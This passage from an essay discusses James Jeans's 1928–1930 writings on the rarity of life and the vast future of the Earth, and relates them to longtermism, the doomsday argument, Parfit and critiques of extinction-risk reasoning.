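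Nobody has a comparable estimate of how often life begins on such a planet. If the chance is one in ten, the Galaxy is full of life, but if it is one in a million million million, the Earth may well be the only inhabited planet in it. No search has yet confirmed life anywhere else.

The Earth's history is weaker evidence than one might expect about how easily life starts. Life appeared here within the first thousand million years, which may mean that it starts easily, but it then took more than 3,000 million years to produce creatures who could wonder how common life is. On planets where life started late, there might never be time for such creatures to evolve. We might therefore expect to find that life started early on our own planet even if early starts are rare.

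### Unimportant or unintended?

Jeans's evidence concerned how many places could support life. Life's rarity does not imply that it is unimportant or unintended, though people often took him to mean one or the other. In an earlier remark quoted by daviddarling.info, Jeans says that astronomy does not know whether life is important, only that it "must necessarily be somewhat rare".

The electrical engineer Ambrose Fleming, a committed Christian, insisted in a 1930 address, *Creation and Modern Cosmogony*, that "Spiritual values have no connection with physical size or duration", and that the small Earth might still be the scene of events of immense importance. One can agree without sharing his religion. If importance depended on size, a lifeless cloud of gas would matter more than everyone on Earth. Life's rarity might even be a reason to value it more.

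The philosopher Susan Stebbing objected to emotional language that made it easy to confuse size with importance. Jeans had written in *The Mysterious Universe* that the universe was terrifying because of its "vast meaningless distances". In *Philosophy and the Physicists* (1937), Stebbing discussed him and Eddington under the heading "The Alarming Astronomers", and Helsing reports that she criticised both for appealing to readers' feelings while explaining science. Her objection applies less to *Eos*, which is more cheerful, but it does apply to the step from astronomy to despair, because a person's fear of great distances is a fact about that person.

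It is harder to tell from the number of planets whether life was intended, because nobody knows how a designer would go about making it. In Jeans's own comparison, acorns exist to make oaks, yet almost all of them fail. Planets might be rare or common whether or not the universe was made for life.

Fleming found a different argument for design in *Eos*. Reviewing it in *Modern Cosmogony* (1930), he argued that if matter is always turning into radiation and never back, there must have been an act of creation at some definite time. Jeans himself writes that the evidence points strongly to one or more acts of creation. But a beginning would not show that the creator wanted life, and Fleming admitted that "we cannot tell" whether other worlds were habitable.

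By 1930 Jeans was writing less carefully than he had in his acorn analogy. *The Mysterious Universe* begins by describing the universe as "either totally indifferent or definitely hostile" to life and ends by saying that it looks like the thought of a mathematical creator. Helsing notes that the *Daily Herald* reported it under a headline calling mankind "just an accident". The physicist Herbert Dingle complained in a review that Jeans was misusing his influence over readers who wanted guidance on religion. Reynolds (2017) is kinder, describing Jeans and Eddington as "modest and cautious apologists".

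The philosopher C. E. M. Joad (1931), in *Modern Science and Religion*, thought that their work mattered to philosophy, but that it was very hard to say how. The mathematician W. L. Edge (1931), in *The Universe According to Sir James Jeans*, admired the chapters on physics but called the philosophical one "deplorable". He had overheard a distinguished scientist say that Jeans began the lecture behind the book by saying "what puny, insignificant folks we are", and that the rest was "Nearer, my God, to Thee".

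## Does a long future create duties? Jeans and longtermism

Fleming and Stebbing both objected to judging human importance by the size of the universe. The length of the future raises a different question, which is whether people alive today have duties to the enormous number who may live after them. Philosophers who think these duties are among our most important call their view longtermism. In *Creatures of the dawn*, an article for BBC Future, the historian Thomas Moynihan (2021) presents Jeans as one of the first scientists to think on this scale.

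Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill define a strong version in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, which appears in the collection *Essays on Longtermism* (2025). They claim that in the most important decisions people face today, an option can be close to the best overall only if it is close to the best for the far future, meaning everything more than, say, a hundred years away. They separately claim that people ought to choose such options. MacAskill's milder version, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), makes improving the long-term future one key priority among others.

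The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The human future could be vast.
2. People who live later count morally, just as people alive now do.
3. Some of the things we do now will affect that future in ways we can predict.
4. The far future should therefore weigh heavily in what we decide today.

### How far Eos goes

In *Eos*, Jeans argues only that the future could be vast. He comes close to a moral point when he imagines old Mother Earth watching human beings, who have only just arrived, burn her forests and put her waterfalls into pipes, and wondering what they will do to her in the ages to come. He also expects humans to use up the coal and oil, but he does not ask whether later generations might want some of it.

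Jeans's advice to the children of the morning, not to worry about the far-off sunset, is about fear of the end. A reader could follow it and still care a great deal about the future generations who will live before then. But Jeans does not ask his readers to care about those people or to do anything for them.

Other people in Cambridge were already discussing whether later lives count for less. In a talk in 1925, the young philosopher Frank Ramsey said he was not troubled that the world would cool and everything die, because at compound discount the present value of so distant an event was almost nothing. At 1 per cent a year, a benefit a thousand years away counts for about one twenty-thousandth of the same benefit today. But in December 1928, three months after *Eos* came out, Ramsey published a paper on saving in which he called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible". Ramsey's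 principle and Jeans's number together give two of the three premises.

### A pile of stamps higher than Mont Blanc

Jeans went a little further in *The Universe Around Us*. He asks the reader to climb Cleopatra's Needle, the Egyptian obelisk beside the Thames in London, and lay a penny on top with a postage stamp stuck to it. The total height stands for the age of the Earth. The penny and stamp stand for the time humans have existed, and the stamp alone for 5,000 years of civilisation. The reader then adds another stamp for the next 5,000 years, and keeps adding stamps until the pile is as high as Mont Blanc.

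Jeans says that even this pile is too short to represent the future that probably lies ahead, and his own figures support this. The obelisk is about 21 metres high and the future he predicts is 500 times as long as the Earth's past, so the pile would need 200 million stamps and be more than twice as high as Mont Blanc.

| Period | Years | Height on Jeans's model |
|---|---|---|
| Civilisation so far | 5,000 | 0.05 mm |
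| Human existence so far | 300,000 | 3 mm |
| Past of the Earth, as Jeans estimated it | 2,000 million | 21 m |
| Habitable future of the Earth, on current estimates | 1,000 to 1,900 million | 10 to 20 m |
| Jeans's future | 1 million million | 10,500 m |

The first edition already mentions that the Sun might run into another star, an asteroid might hit the Earth, or a passing star might upset the planets' orbits. Jeans thought these accidents very improbable and told the reader to disregard them. He took more seriously the chance that the Sun might suddenly shrink into a white dwarf, a small, dense star giving perhaps a four-hundredth of the Sun's present light. He reckoned this could happen if the Sun dimmed by only 3 per cent. But that would take at least 150,000 million years, and the Sun seemed to be skirting the danger rather than heading for it, so he kept his estimate of a million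 million years.

He was less confident in the second edition of October 1930, which adds the risk that the Sun might become a nova, a star that flares up to many times its usual brightness. About six novae appeared each year among what Jeans took to be 300,000 million stars in the Galaxy. If all stars ran the same risk, each would flare up about once in 50,000 million years, or twenty times in a million million years. The Sun's chance of getting through that time without a flare would then be about one in 500 million. Jeans did not know whether the Sun was at risk. (It isn't, because a nova occurs when a white dwarf pulls gas from a close companion star, and the Sun has no companion.) But he now warned that accident might leave only a "truncated column" of stamps, and the phrase "unless an accident cuts it short" also first appears in this edition. Even then he expected a future of tens of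 thousands of millions of years, which he thought the human mind could hardly tell apart from a million million.

Jeans sees drawbacks as well as benefits in this long future. He says he is glad not to be living a million million years from now, when the mountains will have worn down almost to plains. People may have conquered disease and perhaps even death, but life will be "more of a routine and less of an adventure", and more purposeless because they will know that extinction is coming.

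Both editions end with the sentence that brings Jeans closest to longtermism. He says that the main message of astronomy is one of hope for the race and "of responsibility to the individual", because we are laying the foundations of a longer future than we can well imagine. *Eos* has no such message. In speaking of foundations, Jeans assumes that what people do now will last and that others will build on it, which is roughly the third premise. But he gives no argument for this and does not say what anyone should do differently.

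### Moynihan's case for Jeans and Chamberlin

According to Moynihan, the discovery of radioactivity allowed people who had thought they lived near the end of history to suppose that they lived near its beginning. In 1893 an Irish astronomer had estimated that the Sun had already spent about four-fifths of its energy. When the Curies showed ten years later how much heat radium gives off, the *Daily Mail* announced "Radium to the Rescue" and predicted that the Earth would last several hundred million years longer. Jeans is one of Moynihan's main examples, and the history supports Moynihan to the extent that Jeans thought on this scale and mentioned responsibility.

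Moynihan runs together phrases from different books without naming them. He quotes Jeans as calling us "creatures of the dawn" with "unimaginable opportunities for accomplishment" and "unexplored potentialities". The second phrase comes from *The Universe Around Us*, and the third describes the baby in *Eos*, on page 12 according to Today in Science History. "Creatures of the dawn", which gave Moynihan his title, is not in the closing pages of either edition of *The Universe Around Us*. It probably goes back to the dawn scene in *Eos*, where the Polish translation has "children of the morning". Readers who take the phrases as one statement may think that Jeans drew a moral from the baby in 1928, but he did not mention responsibility until a year later.

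Moynihan calls the American geologist Thomas Chrowder Chamberlin, not Jeans, "probably the first 'longtermist'". Chamberlin had helped to devise an earlier theory in which a passing star produced the planets, so he and Jeans had thought about some of the same problems. In September 1928, the month *Eos* was published and two months before his death, Chamberlin told a journalist that humanity was like an infant and only at the beginning of things. Newspapers had been printing Jeans's comparison of humanity to a baby since the spring, so Chamberlin may have read it there.

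Chamberlin's ethics were certainly his own. By 1903 he was arguing that the best actions are those whose good effects build up over the ages, and that harm can build up in the same way. He had proposed in 1899 that carbon dioxide warms the planet, and he thought people should regulate their actions for the sake of generations living tens of thousands of years later and use the Earth's limited resources carefully. In 1910 he described the highest altruism as doing things sound enough to go on doing good long after everyone has forgotten who started them. Chamberlin gives a reason to care about later people, an account of how present actions affect them, and some examples, all of which are missing from Jeans.

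J. B. S. Haldane's essay "The Last Judgment" (1927) takes a third approach. Its narrator, broadcasting to children on Venus about 40 million years from now, explains how human beings destroyed the Earth. They took so much energy from the tides that they slowed the planet's rotation, and eventually the Moon came too close and broke up. They had millions of years' warning, but most preferred to enjoy themselves. A minority bred descendants who could live on Venus, and these people now hope to spread through the Galaxy, which Haldane expected to last another 80 million million years. Jeans also thought Venus might become habitable as the Earth cooled, but declined to guess whether anything would live there.

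For Haldane, then, how long humanity lasts depends mainly on people's choices. He ends by saying that they will escape the end of their world only if they widen their will as they have widened their intellect. He was also concerned about shorter periods, and in the preface to *Possible Worlds*, the collection that includes the essay, he blames much of the trouble of his day on people's failure to prepare for the results of science (Distributed Proofreaders Canada edition, 2016). But in his story, people save humanity by sacrificing individual happiness to the species, and few longtermists would want to copy them.

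Moynihan argues briefly that this way of thinking faded because atomic warfare eclipsed the hopeful story about radium. That may be why people forgot the story, but it is less clear why it should have stopped them from thinking about the far future, since the bomb also showed how much there was to lose. Moynihan compares atomic energy with artificial intelligence and engineered pathogens, which he thinks could also arrive before people are ready for them.

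### Are we really at the beginning?

Earth could remain habitable without humans living on it. Almost every species that has ever lived here has gone extinct while the planet stayed habitable, and a typical mammal species lasts about a million years.

A long life doesn't guarantee wisdom either. Jeans says that the pile of stamps shows what humanity may achieve "if his future achievement is proportional to his time on earth". His own history of astronomy suggests that it won't be, since almost all the progress came in the last ten of his 10,000 generations. Something other than age must have caused that progress, perhaps printing, telescopes or the freedom to argue, and people could lose such things again. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays, that humanity could survive for a very long time and still achieve only a small part of what was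 possible. They conclude that improving the future may matter as much as making sure humanity survives.

According to the doomsday argument, we have reason to suspect that human history will be shorter than Jeans thought, because if it were as long as he thought, he would have been unlikely to live so near its beginning.

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published a simple version in 1993. Suppose that we are observing humanity at a random moment in its existence. There is then a 95 per cent chance that the moment falls in the middle 95 per cent, after the first 2.5 per cent and before the last 2.5 per cent. If only 2.5 per cent has passed, the future is 39 times as long as the past. If 97.5 per cent has passed, it is one thirty-ninth as long. For a past of 300,000 years:

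300,000 ÷ 39 ≈ 7,700 years

300,000 × 39 = 11.7 million years

On Jeans's model, even the larger figure is a pile of stamps only 12 centimetres high. By the same reasoning, the chance that the future will be at least *n* times as long as the past is 1/(*n* + 1). Jeans's future is 3.3 million times as long as the past, so its chance is about one in 3.3 million. For a future of 1,000 million years, the chance is about one in 3,300.

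Gott's method has had some success. When he visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, it was eight years old, and his formula gave an even chance that it would last between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down twenty years later. But the formula uses only age. It gives a woman of ninety an even chance of living another ninety years, which we know is wrong because we have records of how long people live. We have no such record for humanity, but we do know something about the Sun, asteroids and weapons, and an estimate of humanity's future should take that into account.

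The answer also depends on the reference class, the group from which we are supposed to be a random sample. If we count years since the genus *Homo* appeared, about 2.8 million years ago, the upper limit rises to 109 million years. If we count only Jeans's ten generations who knew that the Earth was not the centre, it falls to under 12,000 years. We could also count births instead of years. About 117 billion people have been born so far, and at today's rate of some 130 million births a year, Gott's range becomes 23 to 35,000 years. There is no agreed way to choose between these classes. A class could also end without extinction, if our descendants became too different from us to belong to it.

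Another reply is that our existence is itself evidence for a larger population. Suppose two histories are equally likely, one with 200,000 million people in total and the other with a thousand times as many. According to the doomsday argument, we are a thousand times more likely to find ourselves among the first 117,000 million people in the short history than in the long one, so we should favour the short history by a thousand to one. But if we are also a thousand times more likely to exist at all in the long history, because it has a thousand times as many people, the two effects cancel and the odds are even again.

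The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out an awkward consequence of this reply. If physicists were undecided between two theories of the universe, and one implied a trillion times as many people, a philosopher could tell them that that theory was almost certainly true and that they didn't need to run the experiment. The argument remains unsettled. I would not use Gott's formula to put odds on extinction, but it does show that the claim that we live at the very beginning of human history is surprising, and Jeans's evidence about the Sun could not establish it.

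### From a thousand million years to a duty

The Earth's habitable future is about a thousandth as long as Jeans thought, but this makes little difference to the moral argument. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people with one that kills everybody. He thought the difference between these two was much greater than the difference between peace and the war with survivors, because killing everybody might destroy nearly all of human history. Civilisation was only a few thousand years old, and the Earth would stay habitable for at least another thousand million years. This argument adds a moral conclusion to Jeans's picture of the future, and a thousand million years is long enough to support it.

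Rough estimates support Parfit. With 100 million births a year, a thousand million years would bring 10<sup>17</sup> people, over ten million times as many as are alive now. Jeans's future would bring 10<sup>20</sup>. If every future life counts equally, and humanity would otherwise last the full period, slightly reducing the risk of early extinction could do as much good as saving a thousand lives today. The reduction would have to be at least one part in 10<sup>14</sup> for the shorter future and one part in 10<sup>17</sup> for the longer. Nobody can measure changes in risk this small, so the harder question is whether we can predictably affect the far future at all.

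People have a poor record of predicting the future. Haldane was good at it, but Moynihan points out that he put the first return trip from the Moon in the year 8,000,000, and astronauts made that trip 42 years after his essay. In 1930 a prominent physicist dismissed the dangers of atomic energy as a myth, eight years before the discovery of fission. Most actions have effects that fade or become impossible to trace. A law passed today might help people for a century and then, through events nobody could foresee, harm them for the next ten centuries.

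Extinction is the clearest exception, because it is permanent. Greaves and MacAskill give the example of searching for dangerous asteroids, since finding one in time could save everyone who would have lived afterwards. Jeans had told his readers to disregard asteroids, and in 1929 they could have done nothing about one. In 2022 NASA changed the orbit of a small asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it. People can acquire a duty when they gain the means to act, even if the length of the future has not changed.

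The philosopher David Thorstad has raised a different difficulty, which is that preventing extinction once does not prevent it later. Suppose the chance of extinction is *r* in every century. The expected number of further centuries that humanity survives is then:

(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + (1 − *r*)³ + … = (1 − *r*)/*r*

If *r* is one in six, this comes to only five centuries, however long the Sun lasts. Removing all the risk from this century while leaving later risks unchanged would raise the expected number from five to six, or from 99 to 100 if *r* is 1 per cent. The gain in both cases is one century, which is valuable but not astronomically large.

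To expect to survive for a thousand million years, humanity would need to reduce the risk of extinction to about one in ten million per century and keep it there. Many longtermists believe that we live in an unusually dangerous period and that the risk will fall sharply if we get through it. If they are right, surviving this century could be worth almost as much as Parfit supposed. But their view needs evidence, which the age of the Sun does not provide.

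Some of these duties do not depend on the far future. In another chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that the danger to people alive now is reason enough for governments to spend much more on preventing catastrophes. They use the same cost-benefit analysis that governments already use to decide whether a safer road is worth the money.
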